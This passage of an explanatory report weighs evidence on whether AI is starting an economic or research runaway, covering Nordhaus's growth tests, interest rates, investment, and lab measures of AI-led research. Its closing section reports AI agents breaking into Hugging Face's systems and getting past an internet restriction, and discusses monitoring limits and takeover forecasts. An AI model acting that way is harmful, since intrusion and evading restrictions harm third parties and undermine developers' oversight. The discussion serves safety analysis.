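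That leaves the goods that consumers buy directly, about 2.5% of the economy. If official figures understated productivity growth in these goods by ten percentage points a year, the total would be off by 0.25 points (2.5% of ten). Nordhaus calculated 0.025 points, which is too low by a factor of ten. An error of 0.25 points would be noticeable against measured productivity growth of 1% a year, but far too small to hide an explosion in growth.

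Nordhaus also considered whether consumers might cause rapid growth by shifting their spending towards fast-improving goods. In US data on 89 kinds of consumer spending since 1929, the goods whose prices fell fastest tended to take a slightly smaller share of spending. This slowed growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year.

The tests changed between versions. *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an earlier set of six, in which Nordhaus looked for rapidly falling capital prices and accelerating wages. Four of the six failed, and Hanson gives the same count. By 2017, Nordhaus had replaced the price and wage tests with the ones on elasticity and mismeasurement, so three tests failed and one was ambiguous.

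Nordhaus (2021), the final article, has the same title and six indicators as the 2017 draft. Its opening pages, which the blog post *Professor Nordhaus* (2024) reproduces, differ mainly in what he claims for the tests. He hoped in 2017 that they would provide a "running scoreboard", while in 2021 he called his conclusion tentative but said the tests "can give early warning signs".

### How early the warning would come

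In the model, the economy is already growing by 20% a year by the time capital's share reaches 80%, which anyone could see from output alone. A useful warning would have to come earlier, while capital's share was rising from 40% to 80%. That rise could take decades, as Nordhaus expected when he wrote that the decline of labour would give people time to think about how to organise society. But capital's share can also rise for reasons unrelated to a runaway, so early in the rise an observer couldn't tell whether a runaway was the cause.

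His dates also assume that the trends continue at their old pace, which is odd in a test for acceleration. The estimates of elasticity have a similar weakness, because they describe how well past machines replaced workers. Nordhaus explains why intelligent machines could be different. When an aeroplane needs one pilot instead of two, output per pilot doubles, but when it needs none, output per pilot becomes infinite. Decades of data on the first kind of change might be of little use in predicting the second.

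Fast growth in a sector also barely shows in national totals while the sector is small, as happened with cotton and iron in the industrial revolution. Nordhaus responds that a sector's growth matters to the economy only in proportion to the value of what it sells. That is right for measuring the present, but an early warning requires some indication of how large the sector will become.

Commenters on the forum disagreed about how much the results should change anyone's forecast. One saw them as some evidence against a singularity soon, and said that economic arguments alone would put the chance of one by 2100 below 50%. This commenter thought Nordhaus relied on a fairly short run of data and a model with very strong assumptions, but also thought Roodman's date for infinite output should be at least 20 to 40 years later, because periods of stagnation tend to last.

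Hanson concludes more narrowly that this particular model has failed. He notes that many others are possible and asks whether anyone can find a simple model of a singularity that fits the data better. His reading seems the fairest, because the failed tests are strong evidence against the claim that computers were already causing an explosion in 2014 but only weak evidence against the claim that later machines could cause one.

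### The Stanford tracker

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* turns Nordhaus's idea into a record that its researchers update every month. They look for a change at least as significant as the industrial revolution but much faster. They kept three of his six indicators and dropped the rest, two of them because they are hard to measure regularly.

They dropped the ratio of capital to output because it could rise or fall depending on how capital is measured. Nordhaus counts capital by quality, so a computer that is twice as good counts as two, and capital measured this way should outgrow output. But if each machine produces more and more, output will eventually outgrow the number of machines.

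The tracker has 12 indicators. These were the readings on 1 July 2026:

| Indicator | Reading |
|---|---|
| Output growth | Neutral |
| Total factor productivity growth | Neutral |
| Labour productivity growth | Neutral |
| Real interest rates | Mild evidence |
| Capital's share of income | Strong evidence |
| Capital's share along the supply chain, electronics | Neutral |
| Capital's share along the supply chain, highest of any industry | Neutral |
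| Information-processing equipment as a share of business equipment | Mild evidence |
| Software as a share of software and research | Mild evidence |
| Software and research as a share of private business capital | Strong evidence |
| Growth in energy use | Neutral |
| Growth in electricity generation | Mild evidence |

The two supply-chain indicators measure how close machines are to making more machines without people. Suppose for each dollar spent on a computer, the manufacturer pays 30 cents to its workers, 20 cents to the owners of its factory and 50 cents to suppliers, who split it equally between their own workers and owners. Capital's share along the whole chain is 20 plus 25 cents, or 45%. At 100%, the chain would need no labour, and the stock of machines could grow as fast as their owners reinvested. Of all the indicators, these two most closely match the definition of a runaway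 as a process that feeds on itself, and neither is rising.

To score an indicator, the researchers fit a straight-line trend to its history, usually from 1997 to 2019, and measure how long it tends to stay above or below the line after a shock. They then simulate thousands of later paths, with the trend held flat at its 2010 level, and compare the latest one-year average with the simulations. A value in the top 5% counts as strong evidence, one in the next 15% as mild evidence and one in the bottom 20% as contradictory.

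If nothing had changed since 2010 and the indicators were independent, two or three of the 12 would score mild or strong by chance, and about as many would score contradictory. In July, six scored mild or strong and none scored contradictory. Under those assumptions, the chance of six or more scoring mild or strong is about 2%. However, the indicators aren't independent, since three of them concern software and computing equipment.

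The 2010 baseline matters even more. A share that had risen by half a percentage point every year since 1997 would now be eight points above its 2010 level, and could easily score as strong evidence without having accelerated. The researchers chose this rule because they consider a persistent trend to be evidence. But the two indicators with the strongest scores, capital's share and the share of software and research, are both continuing old upward trends. They show that the economy is still moving in the direction Nordhaus described, not that it is moving faster.

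The Stanford Digital Economy Lab sees "no decisive evidence of transformation at present." The lab rated real interest rates as neutral in an earlier edition of its page, then called the Takeoff Tracker. The rating later changed to mild, but the accompanying comment stayed exactly the same. A small rise can move an indicator into a new category, so a change of label may mean very little.

### US productivity and labour's share in 2026

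In the July readings, capital's share of US income was still rising, so labour's was still falling, but neither labour productivity nor total factor productivity had moved far from recent levels. If AI were replacing workers on a large scale, firms should be producing more per hour as well as paying a smaller share of their income in wages.

Labour's share of income also began falling long before today's AI, although AI might be adding to the decline now. Nordhaus notes that the share rose gradually in the United States from 1929 to 1980 and has fallen gradually since. He warns that some economists attribute much of the recent change to housing or poor measurement. His figures count everything except pay as "capital income", including the earnings of self-employed people and the money that firms set aside to replace worn-out equipment.

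*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) cites an estimate that AI investment, including data centre construction, provided about a fifth of the 2.2% growth in US output over the year to the end of 2025, or over 0.4 percentage points. A new data centre adds to measured output when people build it, even if nobody ever finds a good use for it. This kind of growth therefore reflects what firms expect from AI, and is little evidence of whether AI has made anyone more productive.

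Forecasts of the eventual gain differ widely, and we can't yet tell from the national figures which is right. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise total factor productivity by about 0.7% over ten years. In Wachter and Wachter's most modest scenario, AI adds about 0.8 percentage points to output growth each year from 2024 to 2030.

Suppose productivity growth typically varies by 1.5 percentage points from year to year. By the rough method used earlier for structural breaks, a lasting increase of 0.8 points would take about 14 years to stand out. An increase of 0.07 points a year, Acemoglu's figure, would take more than 1,800 years. Phil Trammell, one of the tracker's researchers, wrote about the earlier edition that there was "still little evidence for a rapid wave of automation" in the national data. The data would look much the same whether AI was having almost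 no effect on productivity or was several years into raising it substantially but gradually.

### What interest rates might reveal

Financial markets could give an earlier signal, because investors act on what they expect. Adam Smith used interest rates in a similar way when he compared Holland with England.

The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish have applied the idea to AI. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have little reason to save now, so borrowers must offer them higher interest. A standard formula for the real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation, is

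r = ρ + g/ψ

Here ρ measures people's impatience, g is the expected growth of their consumption, and ψ measures how willing they are to move spending from one year to another. If ρ is 1% and ψ is 1, growth of 2% implies a real interest rate of about 3%, and growth of 30% implies a rate of about 31%.

A modest chance of explosive growth raises real interest rates much less than certainty would. Suppose everyone is certain that consumption will grow by 2% a year for five years and then by 30% a year for the next five. The ten-year real rate should be about 16%. If they give this only a 10% chance and otherwise expect steady 2% growth, the rate should be about 3.8%, less than one percentage point above normal. Real rates can easily move that much for other reasons, such as government borrowing or a change in central bank policy.

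Heavy borrowing to build data centres could also push interest rates up, even if the data centres turned out to be a mistake. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that fear of AI could do the same, because people who think it may kill everyone also have less reason to save. A rise in rates therefore wouldn't show whether investors expected great wealth or disaster.

Low interest rates are easier to interpret, though not conclusive. In May 2026, investors could get about 2.7% a year above inflation by lending to the US government for 30 years. That rate is hard to reconcile with investors confidently expecting explosive growth, but they could still have seen a small chance of it, especially since people who are uncertain about the future may save more as a precaution, which lowers rates.

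Wachter and Wachter calculate how strong this effect could be. In one case, AI dominates the economy and brings a 4% chance each year that consumption will almost double. For fairly cautious investors, the safe real rate rises only from 3.6% to 4.2%, while the extra return they require from shares rises from 0.4 to 3.5 percentage points. Faster growth would also make government debt easier to repay, which could lower the interest governments pay and hide part of the rise in the safe rate.

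Nordhaus wrote in 2017 that real interest rates would fall to zero as growth accelerated, but his equations seem to imply the opposite. With a savings rate of 20%, output can grow by 200% a year, as it does near the end of his simulation, only if a year's output is nine or ten times the value of all capital. Someone who owned capital that productive would not lend money at zero interest.

### What technology companies' investment implies

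Wachter and Wachter ask how much more productive AI capital must have become to justify what companies are spending. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle together invested $155 billion in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025. The forecast for 2026 is $755 billion, and Wachter and Wachter estimate $1,090 billion for 2027.

They assume that AI equipment lasts about four years, so firms replace a quarter of it each year. If the $155 billion invested in 2022 just kept the stock constant, the five firms had $620 billion of capital. In the model, the best amount of capital is proportional to productivity, so if productivity is multiplied by m, firms will want m times as much capital. Their spending over the four years from 2024 to 2027 then has to cover one year's replacement of the old stock, the expansion itself and three years' replacement of the larger stock:

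2,452 = 620 × [0.25 + (m − 1) + 0.75m]

This gives an m of about 2.7. On these assumptions, the firms would lose money on the investment if productivity rose less than that.

About three quarters of the $2,452 billion is spending for 2026 and 2027, and firms had not yet spent most of that money when Wachter and Wachter published the calculation in June. If spending in 2027 only matched the forecast for 2026, m would fall to about 2.4. That is still a large increase, so the result doesn't depend heavily on the 2027 figure.

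A 2.7-fold rise in the productivity of a small sector has a limited effect on the whole economy. To explore larger effects, Wachter and Wachter assume a 50% chance of another 2.7-fold rise in 2029 and again in 2030.

| Scenario | Further rises | Chance | Addition to output by 2030 | AI's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 5% | 8% |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 20% | 19% |
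| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 58% | 39% |

Even the "singularity" scenario adds an average of only about 8% a year to growth from 2024 to 2030, although growth would be much faster around the two later jumps. The jumps arrive by chance, and nothing in the model makes one improvement lead to the next, so the model can't be used to test whether AI has started a self-reinforcing process.

Wachter and Wachter chose the 50% chance because it represents the greatest possible uncertainty, so the table is also not the companies' own forecast. The investment figures therefore support the first jump but provide no evidence about the other two.

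The estimate for the years after 2030 is based on share prices. US shares pay only about 1% of their price in dividends each year, so if investors want a real return of about 8%, they must expect dividends to grow by about 7% a year. In the model, that growth requires a 4% chance each year of another 2.7-fold rise.

This step is less convincing than the one based on investment. The dividend figure leaves out share buybacks, which also return a lot of money to shareholders. If investors wanted a return only three percentage points above the 30-year government rate, instead of five, the same prices would imply dividend growth of less than 5%.

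The spending could be a bubble. Wachter and Wachter point to the late 1990s, when companies laid far more fibre-optic cable than their customers turned out to need. Managers can all make the same mistake at once, especially if each treats the others' spending as evidence of demand. AI investment is also larger relative to the economy, with the 2026 forecast equivalent to 2.4% of US output, compared with about 1.5% for telecommunications investment at the peak of that boom. Some of the AI money, however, will go to data centres in other countries.

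Firms can overspend even if they judge the technology correctly. If a few winners will take most of the market, every firm may build as if it will be one of them, and the total will be too large. Wachter and Wachter therefore repeated the calculation for each company, assuming it expected to be the sole survivor. The implied rise in productivity still ranged from 2-fold for Amazon to 6-fold for Oracle, so a race alone doesn't explain the spending. But if several of these firms fail, the economy will gain less than the total investment suggests.

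The estimate could also be too low. Cautious managers might invest less than the technology justifies, and so might firms with market power that want to keep prices high. On balance, the investment is good evidence that managers believe AI has become much more productive, since they are risking enormous sums on it, but it is weaker evidence that they are right. The equipment lasts only about four years, so the firms will have to earn their money back quickly, and a bubble should show up in their revenue from customers sooner than it would for a railway or a canal.

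## Measurements and judgements from AI research

A runaway will show up in output, profits and interest rates only once AI has spread through much of the economy. The companies that build AI could detect it earlier, because the feedback would start inside them. Their systems already write code and run experiments for the next generation. The companies can try to measure whether, and by how much, this makes the next generation more useful for research.

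### The condition for a software explosion

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson worked out what a runaway would require. They suppose that AI systems do all AI research and that the number of chips stays fixed, so progress can come only from better software. Better software lets the same chips run more automated researchers, which speeds up research. But researchers make the easiest discoveries first, which slows later progress.

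The outcome depends on r, the number of times software doubles when the total research effort to date doubles once. Software has doubled when the same chips can do twice as much cognitive work. Each doubling takes less time than the one before if r is above 1, and more time if r is below 1. For the whole economy, Bloom's estimate of research effort, mentioned earlier, implies an r of about a third.

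As with population in Kremer's model, the number of researchers rises with the technology, so progress can accelerate even if φ is below 1.

Eth and Davidson illustrate this with one automated researcher that writes a paper a month. Two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can then run two researchers. If the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after that 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If each doubling instead takes 50% more papers than the last, the first three take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months, and all later doublings also happen within eight months of the start.

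Most of their estimates of r come from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI.

| Field | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Reinforcement learning (data needed) | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

They consider image recognition the most relevant of these, but its plausible range is 0.8 to 2.4. They warn against putting much trust in the last figure, which compares the typical algorithm's improvement of 28% a year with growth of about 7% a year in the number of programmers and computer science graduates.

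Eth and Davidson then adjust for improvements that these figures leave out, such as new abilities, and get an r of about 1 to 4. They cut this to about 0.5 to 2 because the historical gains came while researchers were getting more and more chips to test their ideas on. At 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and at 2 it takes about 30% less time. The range therefore includes both slowing and accelerating progress. The adjustment for chips is a judgement rather than a measurement, and its size could determine which of the two they predict.

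A fizzle could also look like a runaway for a while. Suppose software doubles in the first month after full automation. With an r of 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, and software still improves about 30-fold in under a year. With an r of 3, the same four doublings take 19, 12, 8 and 5 days. Good measurements would separate the two cases by the second doubling, but current ones are poor. Epoch estimates that the training efficiency of language models doubles every 8 months, with a range of 5 to 14 months.

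### Whether the loop can sustain itself yet

Full automation hasn't happened yet. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) therefore ask how strong the feedback is while people still do much of the research. Tom Cunningham works at METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems.

The nine economists avoid "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because people mean such different things by it. In a note on the paper, METR (2026) lists Elon Musk and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy among those who use it for any feedback in which AI helps produce better AI. Nathan Lambert, another researcher, reserves it for feedback strong enough to cause superexponential growth. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic reserve it for fully autonomous growth.

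Cunningham and colleagues instead look for "self-sustaining acceleration", in which progress would keep speeding up even if the number of researchers and chips stopped growing. This concept combines the acceleration and mechanism definitions. Full automation alone doesn't guarantee such acceleration, though Good assumed it would.

In their model, acceleration sustains itself if three numbers multiply to more than 1:

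return to research × effect of better AI on research effort × effect of better software on AI

The first number is Forethought's r, measured for today's research. Software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so Cunningham and colleagues set r to 1. They express the third number in points on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points, which makes the third number about 6.5. The second must therefore be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra point on the index has to make AI research at least 15% more productive.

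They compare this with Anthropic's recent experience. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% a point, well short of 15%. At 15% a point, the gain would have been more than ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

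This result is fragile, though. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that software efficiency rises tenfold a year instead of threefold. Using that estimate in the formula lowers the threshold from 15% to about 7%, and a return of 9% would exceed it. An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. If the whole fourfold gain had come during the last eight points, each of those would have been worth 19%. The researchers think the return has been rising, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

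In *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, the futurist Ramez Naam writes that the feedback would have to be five to ten times as strong to sustain itself. Cunningham's figures imply that less than a doubling would be enough. Much of this gap could depend on how far one trusts what staff report. In a METR survey, technical workers put their gains from AI at 1.4- to 2-fold. Spread over the same 16 points, that is only 2 to 4% a point. At that rate, the feedback would have to be about 3.5 to 7 times as strong.

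Even if the feedback passed the threshold, it might later fall back below it. Suppose that two processes each use half the computing power in training a model, and that AI can improve only one of them. Doubling the efficiency of that process makes training a third more efficient overall. The next doubling adds 20% and the one after that 11%, and the total gain never reaches twofold. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts. They also point to evidence that past software improvements helped large training runs much more than small ones. If so, better software would bring smaller gains once companies stopped adding chips.

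Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model a possible later stage in which AI research also speeds up research in other sectors, and higher output pays for more research everywhere. In a simple simulation, automating all software research and 5% of research in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. This is consistent with the finding that today's feedback is too weak, because the simulation starts by assuming this automation. They use "explosive" for any superexponential growth, without the threshold in Davidson's earlier report.

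An acceleration might also stay confined to AI research and similar work. Cunningham and colleagues think AI could improve rapidly at tasks with answers that are easy to check, such as coding and mathematics, but more slowly at the other tasks the economy needs. That would meet the acceleration and mechanism definitions of a runaway, but output might never grow fast enough to meet the speed definition.

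### What the laboratories measure

Public benchmarks test what AI can do, but according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, showing how much AI speeds up AI development requires evidence from inside the companies. In September 2026, Anthropic published a first version of its R&D Automation Index.

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes how the index works. Anthropic examined internal records, such as Slack messages, and rated its research and development work on a scale devised by Epoch. At level 0, AI plays no part. At level 3, it "collaborates", doing large portions of a task under close direction. At level 4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction under human supervision. At level 5, it finds a problem, solves it and deploys the solution without human involvement.

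Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, and more than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above. Claude didn't reach level 5 in any of the work Anthropic measured.

The rise is large but hard to convert into a rate of progress. If Claude did that 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go only about 35% faster. The share also depends on what counts as work. Suppose people used to do 100 tasks, and because AI is cheap they now have Claude lead 35 small extra tasks they would otherwise have skipped. Claude would then lead 26% of all tasks without having taken over any of the original ones.

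Anthropic also used its own models to rate the work. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, notes that other laboratories could reproduce the index and have outsiders validate it. That would at least show whether the rise is specific to Anthropic.

Staff surveys have a different weakness, because people find it hard to judge accurately how AI tools affect their speed, as METR warned when it reviewed Anthropic's risk report of February 2026. In a 2025 METR trial that Cunningham and colleagues cite, AI tools made experienced programmers slower. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also criticises Anthropic for overlooking that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

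Spending is easier to measure but is weaker evidence of results. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced a chart in which daily AI spending by OpenAI's median researcher rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $150 in June and $600 in late August. His best guess is that researchers had just gained access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. The chart shows that researchers found the model worth using, or at least that OpenAI was willing to pay for it, but it doesn't show how much more they discovered.

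Anthropic comes closer to measuring a runaway by testing whether AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of its progress. Woodhouse writes in *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming* that the company acknowledged in autumn 2026 that its pace could be twice that of 2024 and 2025, and concludes that it has largely met its own definition of recursive self-improvement. But that acknowledgement doesn't establish that the pace has doubled, and Favaro and Clark's definition requires full automation, which Anthropic hasn't reached.

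The test also requires AI to be the cause. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes METR's report on this from inside Anthropic. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up in late 2025, and guessed that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration was due to AI. If the pace has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone has made progress 1.8 times as fast, just short of what the test requires.

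METR's report is the best evidence so far that the feedback is already having a large effect, because METR is independent and could check one of the main alternative explanations. Still, the 80% figure is a guess. METR also measured progress with Anthropic's own capability index and relied on unpublished data, so outsiders can't repeat the analysis.

### A higher level and a rising rate

Epoch's public index hasn't shown a similar speed-up. The top score rose from 150 in August 2025 to 167 in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. Epoch puts the trend since September 2024 at 14 points a year. The index's rate of increase almost doubled in spring 2024 and has changed little since.

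The index's steady rise doesn't rule out a speed-up in software research, because much of that rise comes from bigger training runs. If training compute grows four- or fivefold a year and software efficiency grows threefold, the index should rise by 16 to 18 points a year on Cunningham's figures, which is roughly what it has done. Doubling the pace of software progress would add another seven points over a year, but only three or four in the first six months. Companies also use new models themselves before releasing them, so a speed-up would take even longer to show up in the index. But if progress of every kind had doubled in pace across the industry for a year, the index should have risen by about 30 points.

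Naam accepts that AI already helps to improve itself, and he expects faster progress than in nearly any other technology, but he doubts that progress will keep speeding up by itself. If a company's software doubles every year and a new coding assistant makes its researchers twice as fast, the software will then double every six months. If the researchers get no faster after that, growth is exponential again, at a higher rate. Progress runs away, in the sense of accelerating, only if each new generation of assistants speeds up the researchers again.

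AI might also raise the level of the technology without changing its growth rate for long. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare AI agents to robots that help pick apples but may reach only the low-hanging ones. The agents may similarly improve an algorithm quickly but leave the harder discoveries to people. A company that had just started using such agents would see a burst of progress that looked like the start of an acceleration.

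The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whose argument Noahpinion summarises, find that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of progress has cost more than the last. They conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. If so, rising spending has caused much of the acceleration, which would last only as long as budgets kept growing.

### What insiders and forecasters claim

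In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He called the help that AI gave its developers a larval form of recursive self-improvement, and he described progress as one smooth curve that looks vertical ahead and flat behind. But an exponential curve looks this way from every point, so the view from 2025 couldn't show that anything had started. "Event horizon" suggests that the future can no longer be predicted, but Altman goes on to predict what AI will do in 2026 and 2027. His claim is therefore mostly about acceleration, in the loose sense that includes steady exponential growth.

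The Decoder reports that Anthropic has considered three futures. Growth could level off in an S-curve, AI could make companies far more productive while people stay in charge, or AI could fully take over its own improvement. Anthropic thinks the first is unlikely because it has seen no flattening so far. The lack of flattening is weak evidence, since an S-curve looks exponential at first.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was more worried in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry, which is a claim about mechanism. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Amodei called for government regulation and a broader slowdown. Amodei fears a loss of control, but his proposal makes sense only if people can still slow AI down.

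The replies were mostly about who should slow AI development. Altman and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that AI companies would pace themselves safely. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wanted laboratories to rely on independent evaluators. President Trump called the fears "a hoax" and rejected new rules.

Later that month, more than 20 researchers published the paper *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* They included AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Clark of Anthropic and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. According to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), they think full automation could add the equivalent of millions of researchers to the few thousand who now develop the most advanced models. Years of progress might then take months or less. They define the explosion by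 its mechanism and warn of rapid progress and loss of control as consequences.

They say a shortage of chips, diminishing returns or tasks that resist automation could prevent an explosion or stop one. They want governments to act before anyone knows whether one will happen, by putting auditors inside the companies and requiring the companies to report how much of their research AI does and how fast it is progressing. They also propose limits on how fast capabilities may grow. In a passage quoted in Srugim's *'מיליוני חוקרים דיגיטליים'*, they warn that it may be too late to act once an explosion begins.

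*When AI Builds AI*, published in January 2026 by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives a reason to prepare for an intelligence explosion without waiting for proof. An explosion may be difficult to detect in advance or to rule out, and the existing evidence comes almost entirely from what companies choose to release.

Forecasters outside the companies mostly expect slower change, though they often answer different questions. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of experts when artificial general intelligence would arrive, defined as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Their median answer was 2050, assuming it arrives by 2100. This forecast is about when AI will reach a level of ability, which doesn't match any of the six definitions of runaway. The institute has said that recent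 benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

Two other forecasts are closer to the dispute. The first, about acceleration, comes from a study METR published in August 2025. The median expert saw a 20% chance that effective compute, which combines chips and better software, would be growing three times as fast by 2029, while people with a strong record in forecasting gave it 8%. The second, about automation, is Clark's May 2026 estimate of a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor without help by the end of 2028. Either development could happen without the other, or both could happen.

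METR's report from inside Anthropic led many people to move their forecasts earlier. *Quickly, There's No Time*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, collects the new forecasts. Paul Christiano, whose test for a slow takeoff was described earlier, now expects very rapid progress very soon and thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months. If he is right, people could lose control long before world output had doubled within a four-year period. In that case, his test would have given no warning.

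Mowshowitz puts the chance that AI will be able to fully automate AI research by the end of 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He thinks people should have changed their minds months earlier, based on what the companies had already said. But he notes that past observations are noisy, and that a small change in how fast an exponential speeds up can greatly change the predicted date. Forecasts that shift this much after one report are probably not very reliable in either direction.

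### The training pauses of 2026

Developers paused some of their own work in 2026. Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents in an OpenAI test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's technical report says the company discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. OpenAI later paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September, after an agent got past a restriction on internet access, OpenAI announced a wider pause for its most capable models. Anthropic also suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks.

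These pauses are direct evidence against the claim that AI development was already beyond its developers' control. But OpenAI could stop its agents only if it noticed that something was wrong, and it needed about a week to find out what they had done. The amount of activity to monitor is also growing. Anthropic was running about 30,000 agents at any one time in August, according to Mint. Its automatic monitoring flags roughly 100,000 records a week for further checks by machine, and people look at about 50 of them.

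A company that pauses can't make its rivals pause, and Anthropic argues in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* that a pause by one laboratory would only change who leads. It proposes a pause that laboratories in several countries would join and could verify. The pauses of 2026 didn't test whether such a pause is possible, because each company acted after problems with its own systems and expected to start again.

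The pauses also set companies back fairly little. At its recent pace, Epoch's index rises about half a point in two weeks. If software became twice as good every week, a company that stopped for two weeks would return with software a quarter as good as that of a rival that had continued. Companies that can pause now without falling far behind might therefore find it much harder to pause during an explosion, when it would matter most.
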